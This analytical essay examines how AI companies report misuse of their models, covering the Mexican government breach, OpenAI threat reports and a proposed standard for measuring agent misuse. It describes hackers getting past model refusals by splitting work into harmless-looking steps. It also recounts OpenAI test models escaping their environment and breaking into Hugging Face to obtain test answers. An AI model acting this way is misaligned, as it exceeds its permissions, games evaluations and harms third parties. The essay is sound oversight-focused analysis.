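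Gambit therefore had the kinds of material that Jen Easterly had asked Anthropic to publish about GTG-1002: prompts, code samples and failures, including requests that Claude refused. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity, a figure with a narrower and clearer denominator than Anthropic's 80–90%. Because Gambit also had the commands and scripts, anyone it gave the files to could repeat the count.

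Gambit gave some of its files to Dragos, a company that specializes in protecting industrial equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes its analysis of more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos agreed that Claude had done most of the technical work. It also found that Claude, without being asked, had identified a server linked to the utility's industrial controls as a valuable target, and that the attempt to break into it failed. Dragos concluded that current models add no new capabilities against industrial systems, even though it sells defences against such attacks and so had little commercial reason to play this one down. Its analysis is a good check on what the files contain, but a weaker one on whether Gambit's collection was complete, because Gambit supplied the files.

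The number of victims is less certain. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reported that Gambit's first account listed ten government agencies and a financial institution. The April report listed nine agencies. Claims Journal named eight public bodies, some of which denied being breached. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. According to SC Media, the tax authority also dismissed the report. If all three are among the nine agencies and their denials are correct, the count falls to six.

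The denials are weak evidence, because an organization that missed a break-in would honestly say it had found none. But the hacker's files can show that he had an agency's data without showing whose network it came from, since one agency often holds copies of another's records. The agencies' own logs could settle this, but no agency has published them.

The reported size of the theft is also easy to misread. Gambit counted 195 million taxpayer identities in a country of about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

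Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. It released the research at its public launch, when it also announced $61 million in funding. That is a reason to be cautious about its totals, but there is little reason to doubt that the attack happened, because Anthropic and OpenAI both looked into Gambit's information and banned accounts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Claims Journal reports both companies' responses. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It acknowledged that the hacker eventually got past Claude's safeguards, though Claude still refused some requests. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its models had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It thanked Gambit for getting in touch.

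Neither company said whether it had detected the hacker before Gambit contacted it. Anthropic's reply starts from Gambit's claims, which suggests that it hadn't, but it might have flagged some of the accounts earlier without connecting them. OpenAI's wording hints that it detected him earlier, but it also thanked Gambit, which suggests that Gambit told it something new. Each company could have settled this by saying when it first flagged an account, when it banned the accounts and when Gambit first contacted it. If the bans came only after Gambit's message, the hacker may already have had everything he wanted.

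OpenAI's statement is also hard to reconcile with the recovered files. Gambit says that the hacker asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and which credentials he needed, and that OpenAI's model turned stolen data into thousands of reports. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model may refuse to write an attack but still summarize a list of servers for someone who has already broken in. But "refused" would then describe only some of the requests, and OpenAI didn't say how many.

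The Mexican campaign falls within the period covered by Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, but none of the report's case studies describes it or mentions Gambit. The size of the theft can't be the reason, because the report includes the theft of about 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so it may have thought that a breach already in the news was neither. Someone who relied on Anthropic's threat reports would never have learned of the campaign, and the ban totals include the hacker's accounts only as a few among millions.

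The report does credit outsiders elsewhere. Of its nine cases of covert propaganda, two began with tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own investigations and detection systems. Anthropic doesn't say what prompted the investigations in the hacking cases, so readers can't tell how many began with a tip from a victim or a security firm.

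### An attack with no misuser

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent stole credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement.

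Hugging Face could describe what the agent did but could not identify the model behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had considered two other possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had defeated or an open-weight model without any. OpenAI's models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the classifiers it uses for customers. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

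OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity, but it doesn't say when. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack. The public heard about the attack from Hugging Face first, but OpenAI may have known that something was wrong before Hugging Face did.

Nobody had used the models for a forbidden purpose, so this wasn't misuse. OpenAI had no customer to ban or malicious user to describe in a threat report, and it published the case as a security incident. If a criminal had rented the same models and sent them after the same data, Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage and recorded the same 17,000 events, but OpenAI could have banned the account and might have included the case in its next threat report. A company's misuse figures could therefore fall in a year when its models broke into more organizations than before.

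A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and had entered a few more accounts during other tests. It found these smaller intrusions in the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. None of them would appear in a count of misuse, and unless a law on incident reporting requires disclosure, the company decides whether to mention them.

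Yet OpenAI disclosed far more about this attack than about the Mexican one. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, and published a technical report. It had complete records because the models ran on its own computers, and the victim had already gone public and could contradict it. In the Mexican case, OpenAI had records of only part of the operation, and several reported victims denied that anything had happened.

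### What providers' logs leave out

Hugging Face had a record of the attack and didn't know the model. An AI company often has the reverse problem, because its logs hold only the requests that reach it. Five common arrangements leave large gaps in them:

| Arrangement | What the model's developer may lack | Who else might see the activity |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own computers | Any record of use | Victims, firms that rent out servers, police who seize the machines |
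| Work split between several providers | The part done with other models | The other providers, and anyone who finds the attacker's server |
| Stolen access keys | The real user's identity | The key's owner, who may notice unexpected use or charges |
| A model sold through another company's cloud | The customer's identity, and possibly the prompts | The cloud company |
| A customer whose data the provider doesn't keep | A history of earlier requests | The customer, and any reseller in between |

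Anthropic's September report describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on local models in Mali, so the ban had no effect on it and Anthropic can't see whom it is used against. Mali's phone companies might notice some of the monitoring because it draws on their networks, but they would take a risk by speaking about it.

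An app studio in China divided its work between AI providers. It used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model produced profile pictures. Each provider would have seen a fairly ordinary product in its own logs. The whole operation was most visible on the studio's own systems, as it was with the Mexican hacker. Apple and Google could see some of it as the apps' distributors, and Anthropic shared information with them and with the other AI companies.

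Stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider, create a different problem. A French-speaking activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers in a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks, and breached at least 14 organizations. Anthropic had the requests in this case, but they appeared under the names of legitimate customers and were mixed with those customers' normal traffic. A company that counts misuse by account has to decide whether to include the accounts of customers whose keys were stolen.

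The least documented gap involves models sold through other companies' cloud services. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The companies' arrangements with each other and with the customer determine which company keeps usage records and looks for abuse. Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether any of its cases came through such a service, so readers can't tell whether there was little misuse there or Anthropic saw little of it.

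In the case with no retained data, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The platform used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no earlier conversations to search. Anthropic found out about the platform in May 2026 because a classifier blocked part of a grant application for risky research on a virus. The platform's developers had also used Claude through other accounts, which probably helped Anthropic work out what the platform was for. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

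Nobody in this case had suffered a break-in and had logs to examine, as Hugging Face had. A funding agency might have read the grant application, but it would have had no reason to know that Claude had helped write it. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to discover an attack on a company's network than research that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

### Why outside finds don't give a detection rate

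Cases like the Mexican one are a poor test of how much misuse a company catches. A company that finds hundreds of incidents while outsiders find only a few may still be missing many, because both counts leave out the incidents that nobody found, and the ones outsiders find are an unusual selection.

Gambit found the Mexican hacker because he left his files exposed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a similar discovery while studying attacks on Mexican ministries and on water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador between April and June 2026. Those attackers had put a chat program that connects to several AI models on a server open to the internet, where researchers could see their prompts and scripts. Unit 42 considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. This kind of research will rarely find attackers who secure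 their servers.

Suppose hackers run 1,000 campaigns with a company's model in a year. The hackers are careless in 100 of them, and the company catches 60 of those. They are careful in the other 900, and the company catches 90 of those. It has caught 150 of the 1,000 campaigns, so its true detection rate is 15%. Outsiders find 10 campaigns, all of them careless, and the company had already caught 6 of those.

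| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Company's finds ÷ all campaigns that anyone found (150 ÷ 154) | 97% |
| Share of outsiders' finds that the company had also caught (6 ÷ 10) | 60% |
| True detection rate (150 ÷ 1,000) | 15% |

The second calculation is better than the first because it tests the company on cases that someone else chose. Its result is still four times too high, because careless hackers are easier for everyone to catch.

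The measured rate can also be too low. A company that stops an attack while the hacker is still preparing leaves no victim and perhaps no stolen files for outsiders to find. If it stopped 800 of the 1,000 campaigns this early and missed the other 200, and outsiders found 10 of those 200, the company would have caught none of the outsiders' cases. Its measured rate would be 0%, although its true rate was 80%.

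Even the simple comparison requires matching cases across the two lists, which is hard when Gambit describes a campaign and Anthropic's totals count accounts. Victims often can't say which company's model was involved, as Hugging Face couldn't until OpenAI came forward. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the number of unseen cases, a method called capture-recapture, but they need to know which cases are on both. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows this for the Mexican breach, because neither company has said whether it found the hacker before Gambit did.

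## OpenAI's threat reports and the incentives to publish

OpenAI banned the accounts of the hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies, but its 2026 threat reports don't include the breach as a case study. The company has published at least ten threat reports since February 2024. They reveal a lot about particular propagandists and fraudsters. OpenAI also uses them as evidence for general claims about how criminals use AI, but a handful of cases is too little data to support those claims.

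### Ten reports and about 40 networks

The first report, in February 2024, dealt with hackers linked to governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed that May. Later reports mixed several kinds of misuse, until the series narrowed again in 2026:

| Report | Case studies | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | Hacking, influence operations, social engineering, scams and deceptive job schemes |
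| October 2025 | 7 | Three on hacking, two on influence operations, one on scams, one on Chinese surveillance |
| February 2026 | 7 | Four on influence operations, two on scams, one on suspicious approaches to Americans |
| June 2026 | 2 | Influence operations |
| August 2026 | 1 | Influence operation |
| October 2026 | 2 | Influence operations |

In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since the series began, or about two a month. The total leaves out any network that OpenAI banned but didn't write about. Networks also vary in size. One case study in October 2025 combined scam operations from three countries, while one in February 2026 centred on a single account. A year after its October 2025 count, OpenAI gave a total of 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front"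 Influence Operations* (2026). The two totals cover different periods and different kinds of misuse, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the number of hacking and scam networks.

None of the twelve case studies from 2026 is mainly about malware or breaking into networks. The Mexican case shows that hackers were still using ChatGPT, so the change in the series reflects what OpenAI chose to write up. A reader who took the reports as a sample of all misuse would conclude that hacking had disappeared.

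### A think tank full of copied articles

The case method works best when an operation leaves public traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They asked mostly for English posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel.

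OpenAI found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram and followed them to the institute's website. ChatGPT hadn't written the articles there. Investigators checked 36 of those the site linked to its supposed experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. One of the ChatGPT users had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

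An outsider can compare the copied articles with the originals without OpenAI's help. Two days after the report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers listed by the institute said it had falsely claimed to be affiliated with them. Their statements are good supporting evidence that the institute was deceptive, but they don't confirm that Russians ran the ChatGPT accounts. Readers have only OpenAI's word for that. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, and admitted that it couldn't tell how they were connected to the users in Russia.

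To judge an operation's reach, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. These are five of its ratings:

| Operation | Origin | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Little or no engagement, all on X | 1 |
| Stop News | Russia | About 255,000 YouTube views, but no sign that anyone re-shared the videos | 2 |
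| Burke Institute | Russia | Few views of most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Almost 100 articles under fake names in real online outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some quoting a member of the European Parliament | 5 |

Category 3 requires some sign that an operation reached authentic audiences. For the Burke Institute, the report's best evidence is the Telegram followers, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it knew they were real. If most were bots, the operation would belong in Category 2.

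OpenAI has made that kind of mistake before. In 2024 it put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The websites were public, so outsiders could check. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign propaganda, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited flaws in the websites to add material without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating and explained why.

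Figures that come only from prompts would be much harder to correct. The February 2026 report describes a Cambodian romance scam that was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Two pages later, OpenAI explains that its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and that it couldn't verify their claims. Staff reporting to a boss have a motive to exaggerate, and so do propagandists. Bot Mutiny notes that the Russians behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for traces elsewhere. For example, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and OpenAI found matching press reports.

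"Disrupted" also overstates what a ban can do. After OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese operation that attacked the president of the Philippines online, part of the operation's network kept posting on X, where the news site Philstar independently found it.

### Do attackers gain new capabilities?

OpenAI has often argued that criminals and propagandists add AI to old methods. In October 2025 it went further about hackers, reporting that it had found no evidence that they were using new tactics or that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". It said much the same about propaganda a year later. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the company's view that the latest two operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI.

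The published cases support the first part of the argument well. Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, and Chinese-speaking hackers used it to polish phishing emails and repair code. OpenAI's account of the hackers is unusually well supported. Volexity, working outside OpenAI, had already inferred that the group used AI, and OpenAI found that one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent the group's phishing messages.

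The claim about capability is much weaker, because it depends on what "novel" means. OpenAI's test was whether attackers could have found the same help in public sources. Suppose a gang sends 100 carefully written phishing emails a week, and with ChatGPT it sends 1,000. Every email uses an old technique, so the gang would have gained nothing novel by OpenAI's test, but it could reach ten times as many victims. To measure that gain, OpenAI would need to compare similar attackers with and without the model, by hours of work, emails sent or networks entered. It published no such comparison.

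A capability that already exists can still be new to the person using it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said that AI helped the Iranian operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. These operators may not have been able to write fluent English before. But OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI didn't solve the propagandist's main problem, which is distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Most of the Burke Institute's posts got few views, which fits his argument.

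Undetected use biases the evidence towards OpenAI's conclusion. Investigators look for behavior they associate with known attackers, so they are more likely to recognize someone doing familiar things. In the Russian malware case, ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the user asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead. OpenAI believes he assembled them elsewhere, where it couldn't see the result. It would have reported "no evidence" even if he had built something new.

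The claim no longer holds for hacking. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 five weeks after OpenAI's October 2025 report, and by September 2026 criminals were running similar attacks with AI agents. OpenAI may have been right about the three hacking cases it described, but those cases were a poor guide to what other attackers could do.

### Three scam checks for every scam

The October 2025 report contains one of the few statistics in the series. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It didn't say how it made the estimate, what counted as one use, or whether "up to" referred to the best month, the top of a range, or something else.

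A proper estimate would start with a random sample of all conversations. Reviewers would label which ones helped with a scam and which ones checked for one, and OpenAI would publish the ratio with a margin of error. If it instead compared the scam checks and scams that its systems happened to recognize, then

true ratio = reported ratio × (share of scam use recognized ÷ share of scam checks recognized).

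The two shares are unlikely to be equal. Someone who pastes in a text message and asks whether it is a scam has told ChatGPT what the conversation is about. A scammer who wants a message translated has every reason not to, and OpenAI reports that most scammers' requests were simple tasks like translation. Suppose OpenAI recognized 3 million checks in a month, which was all of them, and 1 million uses by scammers:

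| Share of scam use that OpenAI recognized | True number of scam uses | Checks per scam use |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 million | 3 |
| Half | 2 million | 1.5 |
| One-third | 3 million | 1 |
| One-tenth | 10 million | 0.3 |

If OpenAI missed more than two-thirds of scam use, scammers used ChatGPT more often than people checking for scams did. A random sample would reduce this undercount but not remove it, because reviewers could also mistake a scammer's translation for an ordinary one.

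OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If that means at least 2 million, and there are at most three checks for each scam use, then scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month, assuming both figures count the same kind of use. The report presents the ratio of checks to scam uses as good news but doesn't give this estimate.

One check also doesn't offset one scam, because a person who checks a message protects one possible victim, usually themselves. One of the Cambodian operations used ChatGPT to write text messages that it sent in bulk to American phone numbers, so a single request could have reached thousands of people. ChatGPT probably helps many people avoid fraud, but outsiders can't tell from the ratio whether it prevents more fraud than it assists.

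### Why companies publish and why they keep quiet

OpenAI says it publishes threat reports to help other companies and the public recognize threats. There is some evidence that such reports can help. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had banned the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed report for making the link possible.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. The operators of Stop News returned after OpenAI exposed them in October 2024. VIGINUM found that they used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports, so exposure seems to have changed their methods without stopping them. Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove long dashes once people began to treat them as a sign of AI writing, and a company that published exactly how it caught someone would likewise show the next attacker what to hide.

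Publishing also helps a company's reputation and its lobbying. The October 2025 report opens with OpenAI's proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan and the company's ambition to build "democratic AI". A report in which the model refuses to help Chinese officials is good publicity for an American company that wants favourable policies.

But every published case is also an admission that criminals used the product. The Cambodian romance scam involved a customer of OpenAI's API as well as ChatGPT accounts, and a victim's lawyer could quote OpenAI's description of it. Companies also have reason to stay silent to avoid embarrassment, especially if they noticed the misuse late or decided not to call the police. The public learned about the banned ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge from a newspaper. Privacy is a better reason for silence, because a scammer's prompts can contain victims' names,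 messages and bank details, and OpenAI redacts some of the documents it publishes.

Together, these incentives favour publishing cases with a foreign culprit, a refusal or quick ban, and little harm. Many of OpenAI's cases fit that description. Dark Clark doesn't, because OpenAI gave it the highest impact rating of any operation it has disrupted. OpenAI's decision to publish it is evidence that the reports are more than publicity.

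### When the company is also the victim

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on propaganda that targeted its own industry. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people in this group worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. The other group, which OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy.

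OpenAI needs data centers, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. The report doesn't give the number of accounts or posts for either group, so readers cannot compare the size of the campaigns with that of the genuine debate. The report acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns and that OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond their own activity, so a politician who cited it as proof that China had created the opposition would be contradicting it.

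OpenAI also connected the second group to accounts on X that claimed hackers had exposed their ChatGPT data. These accounts hadn't posted any text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the second group because they repeatedly interacted with that group's accounts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This makes coordination plausible, but it is weaker evidence than matching a post to the prompt that produced it. OpenAI, which is the accused party and also holds the records, called the claims about stolen data "entirely false".

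Reports about model copying, or distillation, raise the same problem. Anthropic, for example, has described resellers that collect Claude's answers for Chinese laboratories to train on. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 15,000 accounts involved in a similar effort. The copying harms OpenAI, which could lose business to a cheaper copy, though the headline makes it sound like an attack that might harm ChatGPT's users.

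The number of accounts doesn't show how much anyone copied. If 15,000 accounts each asked ten questions a day, they would collect 4.5 million answers in a month. At 1,000 questions a day, they would collect 450 million. The provider has these totals, can see whether the accounts behave alike, and may be able to trace payments or connections to a particular laboratory. But only the laboratory has the records of what it trained its model on, and even those might not show how much the copied answers improved it. A provider therefore usually has stronger evidence that answers were being collected than evidence of how much they helped.

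These incentives don't make the reports false, and an interested party often has the best evidence. OpenAI had the prompts from the June campaigns, which no neutral party could have collected. It also published details that weakened its own story, putting Tech and Tariffs in the lowest impact category and admitting that it couldn't identify the institution behind it. Without prompting from OpenAI, X appears to have suspended the accounts that made the claims about stolen data, and it later disclosed a similar set of suspected Chinese accounts. X, Meta or a rival AI company with records of the same people could also expose a company that invented a campaign.

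Selection is a harder problem, because even accurate reports can mislead if they cover an unrepresentative set of cases. OpenAI would have less reason to spend months investigating and publicizing a covert campaign in favour of data centers than one against them. Nothing suggests that it has held back such a case, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. The reports are therefore better evidence that a particular campaign existed than of how common such campaigns are.

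### Who publishes what

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detailed accounts of misuse of their own models. OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations but gives no total for banned accounts. Anthropic does publish that total, and has written far more about hacking in 2026. The difference in what their threat reports cover could just as easily come from the interests of the two investigation teams as from propagandists preferring ChatGPT and hackers preferring Claude.

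Microsoft, Google and Meta also see attackers through their other businesses. Microsoft, for example, sells security software and reported the hotel Wi-Fi attacks before Anthropic did. Such reports are often easier to corroborate than an AI company's, because the evidence comes from victims' computers or public posts. Readers learn less from them about how often people misuse the companies' own models. Meta has published a little on this, but only about prompts that a classifier had already flagged. Google reported no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy, which could mean that there was little misuse, that Google detected little, or that it punished offenders under other rules.

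Much of the public evidence about xAI comes from its compulsory reports of child sexual abuse material and its answers to the US Senate about them. Neither source covers fraud, hacking or propaganda. An outsider who counted published cases would find far fewer for Grok than for ChatGPT, but could not conclude from this that Grok was safer.

This evidence about Chinese developers comes mostly from American companies' reports. OpenAI found hackers researching how to automate phishing with DeepSeek but couldn't confirm that they did it. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The same reports described running Chinese models on local machines. The developers of those models would have no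 record of such use, and a Chinese company that did have one would take a serious risk by publishing a case study about its own country's police.

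## What a standard report on agent misuse would measure

Ban totals include no details of individual cases, and the threat reports that describe cases give no totals. A standard report on the misuse of AI agents would have to connect the two, so it would first have to define what to count.

Companies count accounts because they can close them, and the EU's template counts content decisions because platforms remove posts. Neither unit is well suited to measuring misuse of agents. According to VPN Central, the attack on Mexican government agencies involved 5,317 AI-executed commands, which TechRadar reports ran in 34 sessions on the victims' systems. The same crime could therefore be counted as one campaign, nine breached agencies, 34 sessions or 5,317 commands, but it adds a few bans to Anthropic's half-yearly total.

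Hackers can also divide an agent's work into steps that look harmless, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or sessions the group used against its 30 or so targets.

Simpler schemes have the same property. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a group of accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts' coordinated abuse of the service did. A reviewer who judged each conversation separately would have counted no violations.

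### Five linked units

A report could count five things and record how they connect:

| Unit | Definition | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person or group that the company believes is responsible | Finding out whether banned people return |
| Campaign | Related activity by one actor with one aim | Counting cases and comparing them with outsiders' lists |
| Session | One continuous run of an agent | Estimating how common misuse is |
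| Target | An organization or person that the actor tried to attack or deceive | Measuring scope and deciding whom to warn |
| Outcome | What happened to each target | Separating attempts from harm |

Accounts would still appear in the report, but only as something an actor uses. This matters when an actor uses someone else's account. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A count of bad accounts would include the victim as an offender. With linked units, the company can assign those sessions to the criminals and return the account to its owner.

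Anthropic already numbers the actors it reports on, as in GTG-1002. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, indexes Anthropic's reports by these numbers and lists 37 of them for September 2026. Outsiders can therefore follow an actor from one report to the next. But the numbers don't appear in the ban totals, and other AI companies don't use the same ones.

A standard report would need a firm rule for counting targets. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one target or about 201. The clearest rule is to count the organizations whose systems the attacker tried to enter, which gives one target in this case, and to record the 200 customers as part of the outcome.

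A standard report could start from the outcome categories used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (OECD, 2026) classes the Mexican case as an "incident" because the harm happened. The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws a similar line between harm events and near misses. Two categories are too few for hacking, where an attacker may fail, get in and find nothing, or steal a database. A report also needs an "unknown" category, since an AI company often can't see what happens in an attack after its model has written the code.

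The links between units will sometimes be wrong. Two gangs may look like one because they use the same free software, and one gang may look like three. Companies should mark each link as confirmed or probable, and correct the old figures when they merge or split a campaign.

### What to record about each case

Eleven fields would cover most of what the existing disclosures leave out:

| Field | What the company would publish |
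|---|---|
| Coverage | The products included and the share of sessions it could have reviewed |
| Denominators | Sessions and active accounts for each product |
| Violation category | Campaigns by type, from a list that all companies share |
| Severity | Separate ratings for potential and known harm |
| Autonomy | How much the agent did between human decisions |
| How detected | Who or what raised the first alarm, and when |
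| Time to detection | Days from the first violating session to the first alarm |
| Action taken | Warnings, suspensions, bans and notices to victims |
| Repeat actors | Actors that the company had banned before |
| Appeals | Appeals, reversals and mistakes found by rechecking bans |
| Changes in definition | New rules and methods, with key figures calculated both ways |

AI companies can already produce denominators when they choose to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates differ sevenfold because one counts users and the other counts messages, which is a good reason to publish both. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people for a study of how people work with Claude Code. Neither company's threat reports give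 comparable figures for hacking.

The shared list of categories needs an entry for breaking into computer networks, which the EU's template lacks. That entry can list techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, though Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques is a poor guide to risk.

A report should rate the severity of potential and actual harm separately because the two can differ greatly. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The potential harm is great, but nobody has been harmed. Readers can't see this difference in a single risk score like Anthropic's.

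Autonomy is harder to define, as Anthropic's "80–90%" showed. A rougher scale with four levels would be easier to apply. At the first level, the model only gives advice. At the second, a person starts or approves every action. At the third, the agent carries out many actions between approvals, and at the fourth, it attacks a target from start to finish with no approval. GTG-1002 would be at the third level, because people approved the main steps. Companies would sometimes have to answer "unknown", because software can write prompts that look as if a person typed them.

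Time to detection can be measured only for cases the company caught, so the median can rise even when detection improves. A company that catches ten campaigns after one day each has a median of one day. If its investigators improve and also find ten campaigns that had each run for 100 days, the median rises to about 50 days. Readers need the number of cases alongside the median, and preferably a separate list of the slowest ones.

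All of this depends on records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool use, with timestamps and anonymized identifiers for users and sessions. Without those identifiers, nobody could connect a session to a campaign. The paper also recommends that reports name the exact model version so that investigators can group cases involving the same system.

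In 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation. A company with such a policy has to sample its unflagged sessions every month, because by the time it writes a half-yearly report it will have deleted most of them. Customers with zero data retention leave nothing to sample, so their sessions belong in the coverage field as activity the company couldn't review.

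### Estimating what the company missed

A worked example shows how random sampling can estimate the violations that nobody caught. Say that people run 10,000,000 sessions with a coding agent in six months. The company's classifiers flag 50,000 of them. Reviewers then label a random sample from each group:

| | Flagged sessions | Unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Sample | 1,000 | 20,000 |
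| Violations in the sample | 40 | 0 |
| Estimated violations in the whole group | 2,000 | 0 to about 1,500 |

The flagged group is simple. Violations make up 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%, of the sample, and 4% of 50,000 is 2,000.

In the unflagged group, finding no violations in 20,000 sessions doesn't prove that there were none among 9,950,000. If a share p of the sessions breaks the rules, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains no violations is

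(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three": after n clean results, they can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%, and 0.015% of 9,950,000 is about 1,500. So

detection rate ≥ 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 1,500) ≈ 57%.

That figure assumes that every label is right and that the first estimate is exact. But another sample of 1,000 flagged sessions might contain 30 violations or 50, so the flagged group probably contains between 1,400 and 2,600 violations. With 1,400, the lowest detection rate would be 48%.

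It also credits the company with every violation its software flagged. If investigators open only the most alarming flags, they will find fewer than 2,000. A report should give both the number of violations flagged and the number that somebody confirmed and acted on.

A larger sample narrows the range. If 200,000 unflagged sessions contained no violations, at most about 150 would remain in the group, and the detection rate would be at least 93%. But that takes ten times as much reviewing. Reviewers would find more violations for the same effort if they concentrated on sessions that use hacking tools, but they couldn't rule out misuse in the sessions they skipped.

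A sampled session may look harmless by itself, so reviewers also need to see what the same account did before and after it. The company should still draw the sample by session to keep the calculations valid.

### How small labelling errors swamp rare events

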